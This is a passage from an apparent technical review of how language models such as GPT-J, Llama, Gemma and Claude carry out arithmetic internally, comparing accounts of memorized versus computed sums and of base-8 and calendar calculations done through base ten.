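Much of the apparent conflict between these accounts comes from describing the same mechanism at different levels. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 2 is a heuristic neuron, but it could also be responding to a signal that repeats every 10. In GPT-J, the neurons most important for addition mostly respond with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. *Modular Arithmetic* suggests that heuristic neurons may be parts of digit circuits. In a small sample, a neuron for even results belonged to the units group, and a neuron for results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group. Claude's estimate of the sum's size likewise resembles a set of range heuristics.

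Some differences remain:

- **One method or many.** Kantamneni and Tegmark describe one coherent algorithm, while Nikankin and colleagues describe separate rules. Some of those rules concern remainders after division by 7 or 13, which periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 would not produce.
- **Carrying.** On a dial with period 100, 27 and 35 make 62 without any carry. A model that adds each column separately needs one.
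- **The number of neurons.** Nikankin and colleagues needed about 1.5% of the neurons in each layer, whereas the digit groups in *Modular Arithmetic* took in about 60%. The first study selected neurons by their effect on the answer and the second by their sensitivity to digits, so many neurons in the larger groups may have little effect.

The studies also cover different models and problems:

| Study | Models | Problems |
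| --- | --- | --- |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Four operations, operands 0 to 300 |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Mainly addition, operands 0 to 99 |
| Levy and Geva | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B | Single numbers up to 2,000 |
| *Modular Arithmetic* | Llama 3 8B and 70B, OLMo 2 7B, Gemma 2 9B | Three-digit addition and subtraction, mostly without carries |
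| Wen and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Sums of three ten-digit numbers |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Addition, operands 0 to 99 |

### What the accounts predict

None of these mechanisms has a separate component for a particular pair of operands, so none implies that 23 + 18 should be harder than 24 + 18 just because 23 is less common. Training on common numbers should also improve addition with rare ones. For example, a neuron for sums ending in 1 is as useful for 24 + 17 as for 23 + 18, and training on either problem can strengthen it.

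A frequency effect could still arise if the model represents rare numbers less precisely, which would put them slightly out of place on every dial. Heuristic neurons may also more often fail to respond when an operand is rare. Nikankin and colleagues found such failures but did not compare them with how often the operands appear in a corpus.

GPT-J's errors suggest that a model could do worse on rare operands for reasons other than memorization. When it gave a wrong number, the number was ten too low 45.7% of the time and ten too high 27.9% of the time. Kantamneni and Tegmark first suspected carrying, but the operands' last digits were not significantly more likely to add up to more than ten when the answer was ten too low. They attribute the errors to the final step, in which GPT-J also gives strong support to answers ten away from the correct one and tends to favor smaller answers. This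 would explain why it does worse on larger operands. Small numbers tend to be more common in text, so such a bias would produce a gap between common and rare operands without any stored answers. The bias might come from the corpus, like the preference for small digits that Shao and colleagues found.

Levy and Geva think number frequency may explain more about older models than newer ones. Llama 3 8B can add seven two-digit numbers with about 50% accuracy, although there are about 10¹⁴ such problems, far more than any training text could contain.

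For unfamiliar bases, the accounts make nearly the same prediction. Take 27 + 62 in base 9, where the correct answer is 100:

| Account | What the mechanism would do | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heuristic neurons | Support numbers that are near 90, odd and end in 9 | 89 |
| Clock | Turn the period-10 dial to 9 and the period-100 dial to 89 | 89 |
| Digit circuits | Add 7 + 2 and 2 + 6 separately | 89 |
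| Two paths | Combine "near 90" with "ends in 9" | 89 |

Alone, each mechanism would give the base-ten answer, 89, so failure in base 9 fits all four accounts equally well. A model might still use such a mechanism as one part of a longer calculation. For example, *Arithmetic in the Wild*, a 2026 study of Llama 3.1 8B, found 28 neurons that take part in base-ten addition even when the question is about months or hours.

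GPT-4 cannot have relied on such a mechanism alone, because without a chain of thought it solved 82.3% of Wu and colleagues' base-8 sums, none of which has the same answer in base ten. It must have either corrected the base-ten answers or added directly in base 8.

### Comparing the evidence on GPT-J

Many of these experiments used only problems that the model had answered correctly. This restriction makes sense for studying how correct answers arise, but it hides frequency effects, because accuracy is then 100% for both common and rare operands. The restriction matters little for Llama 3 8B, which got 97% of the sums right, but it excluded 77% of the additions and 91% of the subtractions in Nikankin and colleagues' test of GPT-J.

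GPT-J also appears in the original frequency study, but its addition scores vary greatly with the problems and the prompt:

| Study | Operands | Prompt | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Razeghi and colleagues, published version | 0 to 99 | Two solved examples | 80.6% |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | 0 to 99 | Instruction to output only a number | 80.5% |
| Nikankin and colleagues | 0 to 300 | The sum alone | 23% |

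The first two can reasonably be compared because they cover the same range and found almost the same accuracy. In that range, Razeghi and colleagues measured an accuracy gap of 29.2 points by the frequency of a single operand. A gap that large can therefore occur in a model that calculates at least many of its correct answers.

It is less clear what happens when GPT-J fails, and those failures are what produce a frequency gap. A little over half of its wrong replies in Kantamneni and Tegmark's test were numbers, and most of those were off by exactly ten, which looks like a faulty calculation. The rest were not numbers, so GPT-J may not have attempted those sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark mapped its accuracy for every pair of operands, and the Pile is public, so researchers could check whether frequency still predicts errors among operands of similar size.

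The 23% score is not comparable with the other two. Only about 11% of those sums have both operands below 100, and Kantamneni and Tegmark also got much worse results when they gave models the sum alone.

The frequency gaps were largest in multiplication, where there is the least evidence about models' internal computation. The Clock account does not cover multiplication. Nikankin and colleagues studied multiplication in GPT-J, but only with products up to about 520, and roughly a third of those have 0 or 1 as an operand. Many of the products in the frequency study were much larger.

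## Separating memorized from computed arithmetic inside a network

Nobody knows which sums a model like GPT-J has memorized, so its circuits can only suggest how much it recalls. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Reason to Rote* by training small models on data with some random wrong answers, which a model can only memorize.

### Wrong answers among correct sums

The main model was a four-layer transformer with one token per digit. Its training set had 40,000 sums of two numbers from 1,000 to 4,999, about 0.25% of the 16 million possible pairs. In 5% of the sums, the researchers replaced the answer with a random number that was wrong in every digit, so ordinary addition couldn't produce any part of it. For example, 3012 + 2473 equals 5485, but its training answer was 7143.

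When Du and colleagues gave the trained model the correct first digit of the answer, it usually completed the sum correctly, even for problems with planted answers.

The model learned to add before it memorized the planted wrong answers. By step 4,000, it gave the correct first digit for almost all the problems with planted answers, although it had never seen their correct answers. It started switching to the planted answers only after step 5,000, when it had seen each of them about 250 times. At the end of training, it was nearly perfect on both the planted answers and new sums.

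### The correct digit in the middle layers

The trained model might have skipped the addition whenever it recognized a problem with a planted answer. To check, the researchers used the logit lens, which converts the vector from an earlier layer into token scores as if it came from the last layer.

After the third layer, the correct first digit scored highest on about 50% of the problems with planted answers. The planted digit scored highest on about 10%, close to chance with eight possible first digits. After the fourth layer, the correct digit scored highest on about 0% and the planted digit on about 100%. The model had therefore computed much of the correct answer before replacing it. Du and colleagues found the same order in a larger network with the Qwen2.5-0.5B architecture, trained from scratch on this task.

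The correct digit could still play no part in recall. Du and colleagues tested this on a second task, with questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The model has to identify the mentor to reason out the answer, but not to recall a planted one. Removing information about the mentor from the model's activations made it substantially worse at recalling planted answers, though the effect on correct answers was larger. Recall in this task therefore depended partly on an intermediate step of the reasoning.

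The evidence for addition is less direct. Most of the network connections that mattered for correct sums also mattered for planted answers. But planted answers depended on a very large share of the connections, so some overlap was almost inevitable.

Disabling attention heads gave a clearer contrast. Some heads in the first layer read the first digit of each operand, and others read the second digit. Disabling the first-digit heads hurt correct sums much more than planted answers. Disabling the second-digit heads hurt planted answers about as much as disabling the first-digit heads did, but had little effect on correct sums. This makes sense because the first digits nearly determine the first digit of the sum, while recognizing a particular problem takes more of its digits.

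### Heuristic neurons with exceptions

The researchers next looked for the neurons behind individual planted answers. For 3536 + 4028, the correct answer is 7564 and the planted one was 6108. The neuron that mattered most for recalling 6108 responds to sums from 2,000 to 4,000 and from 7,000 to 9,000, much like the range neurons in Llama 3 8B. Its activation on this problem fell from 2.07 at training step 1,000, before the model had memorized the planted answers, to 0.18 by the end of training, although its overall pattern hardly changed.

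Du and colleagues call this an "outlier heuristic". The neuron still follows its general rule except on one problem, where it helps the model produce the planted answer.

This suggests a way to undo the memorization. The researchers ran the final model but replaced its MLP activations, one layer at a time, with those from step 1,000. Doing this in the later layers greatly weakened recall of the planted answers, while accuracy on new sums was 100%. The same neurons therefore contribute to both addition and recall, but their responses can be separated. The method requires a checkpoint that can already add but has not yet memorized the answers, and a model pretrained on ordinary text may never pass through such a stage.

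Other small networks differ in how cleanly memorized and computed arithmetic separate. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number, and made some of the training answers wrong. Neurons with regular, repeating weights did the addition, while neurons with irregular weights memorized the wrong answers. Removing the irregular neurons reduced memorization and kept accuracy on new problems high.

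Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, used a more common type of neuron and made up to 80% of the training answers wrong. Removing whole neurons improved accuracy on new problems only a little, but keeping just the strongest repeating pattern in each neuron's weights made it nearly perfect. The network had learned to add, but the weights that fit the wrong answers hid this in its output.

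### Removing rarely used weights from OLMo 2

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for a general sign of memorization in the weights of OLMo 2 7B. Like other pretrained models, it has no planted answers to mark what it has memorized.

Loss curvature measures how sharply a model's prediction error, or loss, rises when its weights shift in a particular direction. Curvature can be high for a single memorized passage, because a small shift spoils the recitation. But the pattern reverses when researchers average over many texts, as Goodfire explains in *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an article about its own study. A shift that spoils one passage barely changes the average loss, while a shift in weights that most texts use changes it a lot.

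An invented example with a million predictions shows how this works:

| What the weights do | Predictions affected | Curvature on each | Average curvature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handle ordinary grammar | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Recite one passage | 50 | 100 | 0.005 |
| Carry out every addition | 50 | 100 | 0.005 |

Merullo and colleagues split each weight matrix *W* into components:

*W* = Σ *C*ᵢⱼ *u*ᵢ*v*ⱼᵀ, with estimated curvature λᵢ*μ*ⱼ for each component

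Here *v*ⱼ is a pattern in the matrix's input and *u*ᵢ is a pattern in its output. *μ*ⱼ measures how strongly the input pattern occurs across a sample of about 20 million tokens, λᵢ measures how sensitive the loss is to the output pattern, and *C*ᵢⱼ is the component's weight. The researchers kept the highest-curvature components, enough to make up 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero. They edited two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23 to 25. They chose the layers and the threshold by testing on passages the model was known to recite.

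They compared the edit with BalancedSubnet, an earlier method that learns which weights to disable in order to suppress a chosen set of passages. The results were (in percent):

| Task | Original model | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reciting training passages | 99.9 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Reciting historical quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 | 60.0 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
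| School math word problems | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Trivia from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| Trivia with a source text | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| Logical deduction with three objects | 56.4 | 60.8 | 56.8 |
| True-or-false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |

After the curvature edit, the model kept 66% to 74% of its original accuracy on math, 74% to 86% on recalling facts and 95% to 106% on logical reasoning. In one word problem, the edit left the model's steps unchanged but caused it to end with 20 + 80 + 160 = 220 instead of 260.

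### Stored sums or specialized weights

Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations for the loss of arithmetic but do not decide between them. The model may have memorized the problems, or exact calculation may depend on weights that do little else.

Removing low-curvature weights cannot show whether a model memorizes or computes its arithmetic. Weights that carry out every addition have the same average curvature as weights that recite one passage, if both affect equally few predictions. Low curvature therefore indicates that the model rarely uses a component, whether or not that component stores an answer. If addition were rare enough in the sample used to measure curvature, the edit would remove a general adding mechanism along with the recited passages.

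Edits unrelated to memorization can also damage arithmetic. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers from three models, and average accuracy on problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 fell to 29%. Removing certain single layers also made models fail to close brackets in computer code, which they could hardly do for new programs by recalling stored answers.

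However, general damage does not fully explain the result in OLMo 2. BalancedSubnet harmed the prediction of ordinary text slightly more than the curvature edit did, yet multi-step arithmetic lost only 2 points, compared with 17.6 after the curvature edit. Arithmetic must depend particularly heavily on something the curvature edit removed. This could still be stored sums, since BalancedSubnet targeted passages of text and would not be expected to remove them.

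The edit may also have removed memorized parts of a calculation, such as a table of single-digit sums like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Damaging the table would cause errors even on sums the model had never seen. Goodfire similarly compares the model to people, who rely on memorized multiplication tables for mental arithmetic.

Measuring curvature on a sample made up entirely of different sums could help separate memorized from computed arithmetic. Weights that help with every addition would have high curvature, while weights that store the answer to one sum would have low curvature. Weights that store a table of single-digit sums would fall in between, because each entry helps with many problems. If the network could still do arithmetic without the low-curvature weights, it could not depend much on stored answers to whole problems.

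The choice of sample does matter in image classifiers. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) trained networks on pictures with some wrong labels. Memorized labels separated more cleanly from general skill when the researchers measured curvature only on correctly labeled pictures. They also showed mathematically, in a simple linear model, that weak but useful features can mix with memorized noise, so removing the noise also removes useful information.

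In OLMo 2, the edit hardly changed recall of common kinds of facts, such as a country's largest city, but accuracy on companies' chief executives, among the rarest kinds, fell by 78%. If accuracy on sums also fell most for rare operands, that would be consistent with stored answers, but also with a general mechanism that represents rare numbers with rarely used weights. This check would therefore be less informative than measuring curvature on sums.

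### Recall and calculation in the same answer

When Du and colleagues' model answers 7143 to 3012 + 2473, it recalls that answer but has also computed much of the correct one. A model can therefore use both recall and computation on the same problem, so the labels "memorized" and "computed" apply better to the separate steps that lead to an answer than to the whole process.

The planted answers were wrong, whereas most sums in a pretraining corpus are presumably right. Once a model can add reliably, a correct sum in its training text produces little error, so training does little to make the model store the answer separately. A model that multiplies badly makes larger errors, and storing common products would reduce them. This might help explain why GPT-J's accuracy gap between common and rare operands was much larger for multiplication than for addition, although none of these experiments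 tested this explanation.

### From small models to large ones

The small models show that one network can add and memorize with the same neurons, but they are weaker evidence that large pretrained models do so. Du and colleagues' model was trained only on addition and went through its training set about 600 times. The order of learning also varies between small networks. Liu and Lu found that theirs began to memorize wrong answers before it fit the correct ones, the reverse of the order in *Reason to Rote*.

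In *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a pretrained model, Llama 3.2 3B, to add four numbers but to reply with a meaningless code whenever the last two formed one of ten chosen pairs, such as 91 and 497. They then adjusted the neurons whose activity best predicted which kind of answer the model would give, which turned 92.3% of the memorized replies into correct sums. The reported percentages would fit a test of only 13 problems, so the exact figure means little. The model also learned the memorized replies during fine-tuning, which may store them differently from pretraining.

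*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that disabling a tiny fraction of Pythia-1B's parameters stopped it from reciting sequences it had memorized during pretraining, without affecting its predictions on other text. This doesn't show whether the model could still add, because losing arithmetic would barely change its average performance on ordinary text.

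## Base-8 and calendar sums calculated through base ten

A model that calculates internally only in base ten can still answer a base-8 question by correcting its base-ten answer. It could also answer a question about months by adding two numbers and then converting the total to a month. Two studies of open models found evidence of this two-step approach, although one of the models rarely got the correction right.

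### Sums that are one too high

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, approached base 8 through a simpler task they call off-by-one addition. They showed language models a list of sums whose answers were all one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, and ended the list with "3 + 3 =". A model that follows the examples answers 7 instead of the ordinary 6.

All six models followed the examples at least some of the time, and did better with more examples. Llama 3 8B and Microsoft's Phi-4 were nearly perfect with eight examples. The correct answer never appeared among the examples, so the models could not have copied it.

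To find out how a model does this, the researchers examined Google's Gemma 2 9B on single-digit sums. They gave it two prompts, one with off-by-one examples and one with the same sums answered correctly. They then used path patching, a form of patching that lets a change reach only one chosen destination, such as another attention head or the final scores. If replacing a head's output with its output from the correctly answered prompt moves the answer from 7 back toward 6, the path from that head to the destination carries part of the extra 1.

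The researchers measured this with the difference between the model's scores for the two answers:

*F* = score for 6 − score for 7

*r* = (*F* after the patch − *F* on the off-by-one prompt) / (*F* on the off-by-one prompt − *F* on the ordinary prompt)

Suppose *F* is 7 on the ordinary prompt and −1 on the off-by-one prompt, and a patch raises the latter to 1. Then *r* is 2 / (−8), or −25%. At −100%, the model would favor 6 as strongly as it does after ordinary examples. One of the most influential heads had an *r* of −27%, so even that head accounts for only part of the extra 1.

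### Three groups of attention heads

Of Gemma's 672 attention heads, 18 stood out, and the researchers sorted them into three groups:

| Group | Heads | What they attend to | Proposed role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous-token heads | 8 | The equals sign just before each example's answer | Register that the answer is not the expected one |
| Function-induction heads | 6 | The answers in the examples, from the last equals sign | Bring the extra 1 to the new sum |
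| Consolidation heads | 4 | Mainly the current token, in the last two layers | Settle on a final answer |

In the proposed account, Gemma has already computed a provisional answer of 2 at the equals sign in "1 + 1 = 3". At the next token, 3, a previous-token head attends to the equals sign and records the mismatch. At the end of "3 + 3 =", Gemma computes a provisional 6, and the function-induction heads retrieve the mismatch from the examples and shift the answer to 7.

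Ablation supports the central part of this account. With 16 examples, Gemma got 86% of the off-by-one sums right. Replacing the outputs of the six function-induction heads with those from the ordinary prompt reduced this to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary answer every time. Setting the six heads' outputs to zero, or to their average on ordinary sums, had the same result. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect. Gemma can therefore add normally without the function-induction heads, but needs them to add the extra 1.

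The timing also fits, because the logit lens scores on the two prompts began to differ clearly only after layer 25 of 42.

They also transplanted the heads' outputs into a prompt with no addition, "2 = 2" followed by "3 =". Gemma would normally answer 3, but the transplanted outputs favored 4. This test used the six heads and three weaker ones, and each had a different effect. For example, one raised the score of the next number, while another lowered the score of the original number. So the heads carry something close to a general instruction to add 1, which works on numbers that Gemma did not get by adding.

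The account is incomplete because the 18 heads alone recovered only 78.4% of the difference between the two prompts. The researchers found similar groups in Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, although the consolidation heads in Mistral were less distinct.

### Correcting a base-ten sum

Ye and colleagues then prompted Gemma with 32 solved base-8 sums, such as 25 + 16 = 43, followed by an unsolved one. Wu and colleagues had named the base in their prompts, but here Gemma had to infer the rule from the examples. The numbers being added all had two digits, and so did every answer in both base 8 and base ten.

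When the researchers ablated the six function-induction heads, base-8 accuracy dropped and Gemma went back to base-ten answers. It seems odd that heads which add 1 should matter in base 8. The researchers' explanation is that the early layers add in base ten and the late layers correct the result. They wrote out one possible algorithm, which depends on the total in the units column:

| Total in the units column | Example | Base-ten answer | Correction | Base-8 answer |
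| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 or less | 60 + 16 | 76 | None | 76 |
| 8 or 9 | 13 + 35 | 48 | Change the 8 to 0 and the 4 to 5 | 50 |
| 10 or more | 25 + 16 | 41 | Change the 1 to 3 | 43 |

Both corrections add 2 to the base-ten answer, which is why heads that can shift a number might help. The difference between them matters because Gemma writes one digit at a time. To turn 48 into 50, it has to change the left digit before writing the right one.

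The researchers gave Gemma 100 prompts of each kind and recorded which digits differed from the base-ten answer:

| Kind of sum | Neither digit | Right digit only | Left digit only | Both digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction needed (60 + 16) | 93 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Both digits need changing (13 + 35) | 68 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Right digit needs changing (25 + 16) | 83 | 14 | 0 | 0 |

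Gemma left the base-ten answer unchanged in 93 of the 100 cases where it was already correct. In the two sets of cases where the answer needed correcting, Gemma left it unchanged 68 and 83 times and fully corrected it only 16 and 14 times. For sums like 13 + 35, Gemma raised the left digit 32 times, but in half of these it kept the base-ten digit on the right. That would give 58, which is not a valid base-8 number.

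Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma can learn a simple rule like "add 2" but has difficulty learning that the rule applies only under a certain condition. The counts suggest that it is partly sensitive to the condition. It changed at least one digit in 32% of sums like 13 + 35, compared with 7% of sums that needed no change. For sums like 25 + 16, the rate was only 14% to 17%, which is not convincingly different from 7% with 100 prompts of each kind.

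These corrections may hardly have helped. If the operands were a uniform random sample within the study's limits, about 64% of the sums would need no correction, 17% would be like 13 + 35 and 19% like 25 + 16. Gemma's overall accuracy would then be:

0.64 × 93% + 0.17 × 16% + 0.19 × 14% ≈ 65%

A model that always added in base ten would score about 64%. Gemma's few correct corrections would barely offset its unnecessary ones. But the researchers reported a substantial drop in base-8 accuracy after ablation, so their main test may have had a larger share of sums with a carry.

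### What the base-8 ablation supports

With the six heads ablated, Gemma kept both base-ten digits in all 300 prompts. This is good evidence that it had the base-ten answer available and that its corrections depended on these heads.

This evidence does not support the rest of the algorithm, since nobody found a component that checks whether the units add up to 8 or more. Gemma might instead shift the answer more or less often depending on how closely a sum resembles the examples, without representing a carry threshold.

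Besides removing a correction, the replacement outputs may have pushed the model toward the base-ten answer. They came from a run with base-ten examples, and these heads slightly favor the ordinary answer after ordinary sums. For off-by-one addition, the researchers ruled this out as the main cause by setting the outputs to zero, but they report no such check for base 8.

A small, preliminary experiment by Ye and colleagues suggests that choosing between rules is hard to learn. They trained a three-layer transformer on ordinary sums mixed with sums whose answers were two too high. Five examples in each prompt showed which rule to use. The trained network got 16.0% of the ordinary sums and 10.6% of the off-by-two sums right. It got 75.7% right on off-by-one sums, which it had never seen in training, so it had apparently averaged the two rules instead of choosing one.

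Gemma's results are also weak evidence of how GPT-4 adds in base 8. GPT-4's prompts stated the base, and it solved 82.3% of its sums. If it also calculated in base ten and then corrected the answer, it did so far more reliably than Gemma.

### The "add 22" shortcut

Adding 2 is enough only when the units column alone carries. A carry in the eights column requires adding 20, and carries in both columns require adding 22:

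| Columns that carry in base 8 | Example | Base-ten answer | Add | Base-8 answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 60 + 16 | 76 | 0 | 76 |
| Units | 25 + 16 | 41 | 2 | 43 |
| Eights | 52 + 41 | 93 | 20 | 113 |
| Both | 57 + 46 | 103 | 22 | 125 |

Gemma's sums all had two-digit answers, so they never needed a correction of 20 or 22. But GPT-4 produced part of this pattern in an earlier experiment. Ye, Axmed and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer*, had GPT-4 write instructions that an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, then used to do the sums. GPT-4 saw base-8 examples without being told the base. After three rounds of revision, its instructions were to add the numbers normally, then add 2 if both were below 50 and 22 if either was 50 or more.

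GPT-4's rule works for 57 + 46, because one number is above 50 and both columns carry. It fails for 52 + 41, where it gives 115 instead of 113, because the units don't carry. It also fails for 34 + 45, where it gives 79 + 2 = 81 because both numbers are below 50. Both columns carry, so the correct answer is 101.

The rule succeeds as often as it does because larger numbers are more likely to carry in the eights column. It gives the right answer for about 52% of all sums of two two-digit base-8 numbers with at least one carry. The older model scored only 35% with the rule on the sums that the researchers used to compare prompts, so it probably also made mistakes in following the rule.

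The older model got an average of 37% of base-8 test sums right over five runs when its prompts contained base-ten rules that GPT-4 had worked out from examples, even though these rules never mentioned base 8. When the prompt told it to add in base 8, it got only 17% right, or 28% after GPT-4 had improved the prompt.

GPT-4 wrote down the rule "add 22". The experiment shows that such a shortcut can raise a score, but it did not examine the inside of either model, so it does not show that any model uses the shortcut internally. GPT-4 also had trouble recognizing the base. When the researchers hinted that the sums might use a different base, it suggested base 80 in at least one case.

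### Months, weekdays and hours

Calendar questions are a more natural test of the same ability. The months start again after 12, so finding the month six months after August is like finding the last digit of a sum in base 12. August is month 8, and 8 + 6 is 14. Subtracting 12 leaves 2, which is February.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* examines whether Llama 3.1 8B calculates this way. Earlier research had found that language models represent the months as points on a circle, so Llama could plausibly start at August and move half a turn around it instead, without ever representing the number 14.

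On a circle, going from December to January is no different from going from March to April. But the researchers found that accuracy depended heavily on whether the answer passed the end of the cycle (in percent):

| Questions about | Within the first cycle | Past the end once | Past the end twice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Months | 100.0 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| Weekdays | 95.2 | 87.8 | 25.0 |
| Hours on a 24-hour clock | 100.0 | 81.1 | 17.8 |

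This pattern suggests that the model adds first and then has trouble converting larger totals. Larger offsets could also be harder for some other reason, so the researchers looked for the total itself inside the model.

They patched a smaller part of the activations than usual. For each task, they trained a search procedure to find up to 16 directions in the model's activations that carried the result, then copied only those directions from one prompt to another. The result appeared at the last token of the prompt, in layer 18 of 32.

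In one experiment, the researchers ran the model on "6 + 8 =" and copied, or "patched", the result into a question about months. If the model represents months as numbers at this point, it should answer February, whatever the original question was. At layer 18, patching produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, this was about as often as the model gave the right answer without patching.

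In the opposite direction, they copied the result of "six months after August" into an unrelated addition problem. The model tended to answer 14 but sometimes answered 114, perhaps because calendar sums are so small that the model never sets the hundreds digit. Counting answers like 114, the model gave the predicted total more than 60% of the time. The copied result never made the model more likely to name a month.

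The clearest evidence against the circle comes from pairs of questions with the same answer. Totals of 3 and 15 both mean March, but patching their activations into addition problems made the model produce different numbers, so at layer 18 it had not yet reduced 15 to 3. Circular patterns for the answer did not appear at the last token until layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

The evidence for weekdays is less consistent. Patching a weekday question into an addition problem gave a number consistently four too high, so a total of 6 came out as 10. The researchers allowed for this by counting Monday as 5, but in another experiment they got the best results by counting Saturday as 0. They say they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

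### Correct totals behind wrong answers

Llama gets "twenty months after October" wrong. October is month 10, so the total is 30 and the answer is June. When the researchers patched the results of questions like this into addition problems, the model gave the correct total 63% of the time. It had often added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month.

A model that solves base-9 sums through base ten could likewise add correctly and then convert the result incorrectly. Researchers could test this by patching activations from base-9 sums into ordinary sums and checking whether the model outputs the base-ten total, as happened with month sums.

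The conversion from total to month does not seem to be a general skill. The researchers also asked Llama questions such as "What is (6 + 8) mod 12?", where "mod 12" means the remainder after dividing by 12. Llama did poorly for most divisors, including 7, 12 and 24. It also did worse on these questions than on calendar questions whose totals covered the same range. If Llama had a procedure it could adjust to different cycle lengths, it should have been able to use it here.

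Llama may instead have learned a separate conversion for each kind of cycle. There are few enough cases to memorize, since totals up to 36 cover every month question in the test. Llama could have memorized that 14 goes with February while still computing 6 + 8. The researchers did not study this last step, so this explanation is a guess. The word "mod" may also have added to the difficulty, and Llama had to answer without writing out its working.

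### Twenty-eight shared neurons

The researchers traced much of the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18. They picked neurons that write mainly to the directions carrying the result of ordinary addition. Nearly all the neurons that met the same test for months, weekdays or hours were among the 28.

Disabling the 28 neurons reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Disabling all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%, and most of the new errors were on sums of two large numbers.

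The neurons' responses repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, like the dials in the Clock account of addition. None repeats every 7, 12 or 24. One neuron with a period of 10 responds the same way to "seven hours after 06:00" and "seventeen hours after 16:00", because the last digits are 6 and 7 in both. It also responds to "seven months after June", although a period of 10 has no special meaning on a clock or a calendar.

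Two of the neurons track whether the total is odd or even. When the researchers disabled only these two, the model gave less probability to the right month and more to the months next to it. Whether the total is odd or even isn't enough to identify the month, but it helps rule out the neighboring ones.

The researchers also trained probes on ordinary addition to find the directions for each cycle, then used those directions to change the total in calendar questions. For "four months after March", they could set the total to 6 instead of 7, so that the model should answer June instead of July. This generally worked, but they had to make the signal ten times stronger than normal, which they take as a hint that the cycles alone may not fully control the answer.

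These findings all come from one model and from questions about adding time. Models might use a different method for questions about subtracting time, such as "What month is four months before July?"

### Networks trained on many bases

Llama and Gemma learned from text in which nearly all numbers are in base ten. Their reliance on base ten could come from that text or from a limitation of transformers. Experiments on small networks suggest that it comes from the text.

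Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained ten-layer transformers from scratch to convert numbers to other bases, one digit at a time. Each prompt gives a number *N* from 0 to 999, a base *B* from 2 to 30 and a position *D*, counted from 0 on the right. The network has to produce the digit at that position:

digit = ⌊*N* / *B*ᴰ⌋ mod *B*

The brackets mean rounding down. For the middle digit of 100 in base 9, *D* is 1. Dividing 100 by 9 and rounding down gives 11. Dividing 11 by 9 leaves a remainder of 2, which is the middle digit. The full base-9 number is 121.

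Three such networks averaged 99.83% on pairs of numbers and bases absent from their training data. A transformer can therefore take the base as part of its input and calculate accordingly, at least when its training requires it, so the architecture alone probably does not explain failures in base 9.

The result does not show that the networks could handle a new base. Each test set combined 100 numbers with five bases, but all five bases also appeared in training with other numbers. About 97% of the 29,000 possible pairs were in the training data. A network tested on 100 in base 9 had usually seen 99 and 101 in base 9, whose middle digits are also 2. It could have learned a separate method for each base, or inferred the answer from neighboring numbers. A stricter test would leave one base out of training. The networks also only converted numbers and did not add them, so they never had to carry.

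Darade and Thorat tested whether the networks followed the formula. Probes at the position of *D* could recover quantities such as *N* / *B*ᴰ almost perfectly, as if the network were working through the steps, but patching showed that the output did not use these quantities. The researchers replaced the information that the output drew from this position with information from another prompt. The answer never changed when the other prompt had a different number or a different base. When the other prompt differed only in *D*, the answer switched to that prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. The output used this position only to determine which digit to produce.

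The number, the base and the position seem to reach the output mostly by separate routes, and the researchers have not explained how the network combines them there. The researchers could also read some of the intermediate quantities from untrained networks with random weights, so a successful probe may not show that a model learned to compute the quantity. The same doubt applies to the probes that read carries in Llama 3 8B. The patching results for Llama's calendar sums are stronger evidence because patching changed the model's answers.

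### Where the base-ten cycles come from

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for cycles in the vectors that many kinds of language model use to represent numbers. They found cycles of 2, 5 and 10 in every system trained on ordinary text, including non-transformer models and simple word vectors that predate large language models. The frequency of each number in the text follows the same cycles, probably because people favor round numbers.

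The counts alone are not enough to make the cycles useful, however. The researchers replaced every number in the training text with a random one, keeping the overall frequencies the same. A transformer trained on this text still had cycles of 2, 5 and 10, but a linear probe could no longer recover a number's remainder after division by 10. Training evidently has to include numbers in meaningful contexts. Architecture also matters. With an LSTM, an older type of network, the probe did no better than chance even when the model was trained on the original text.

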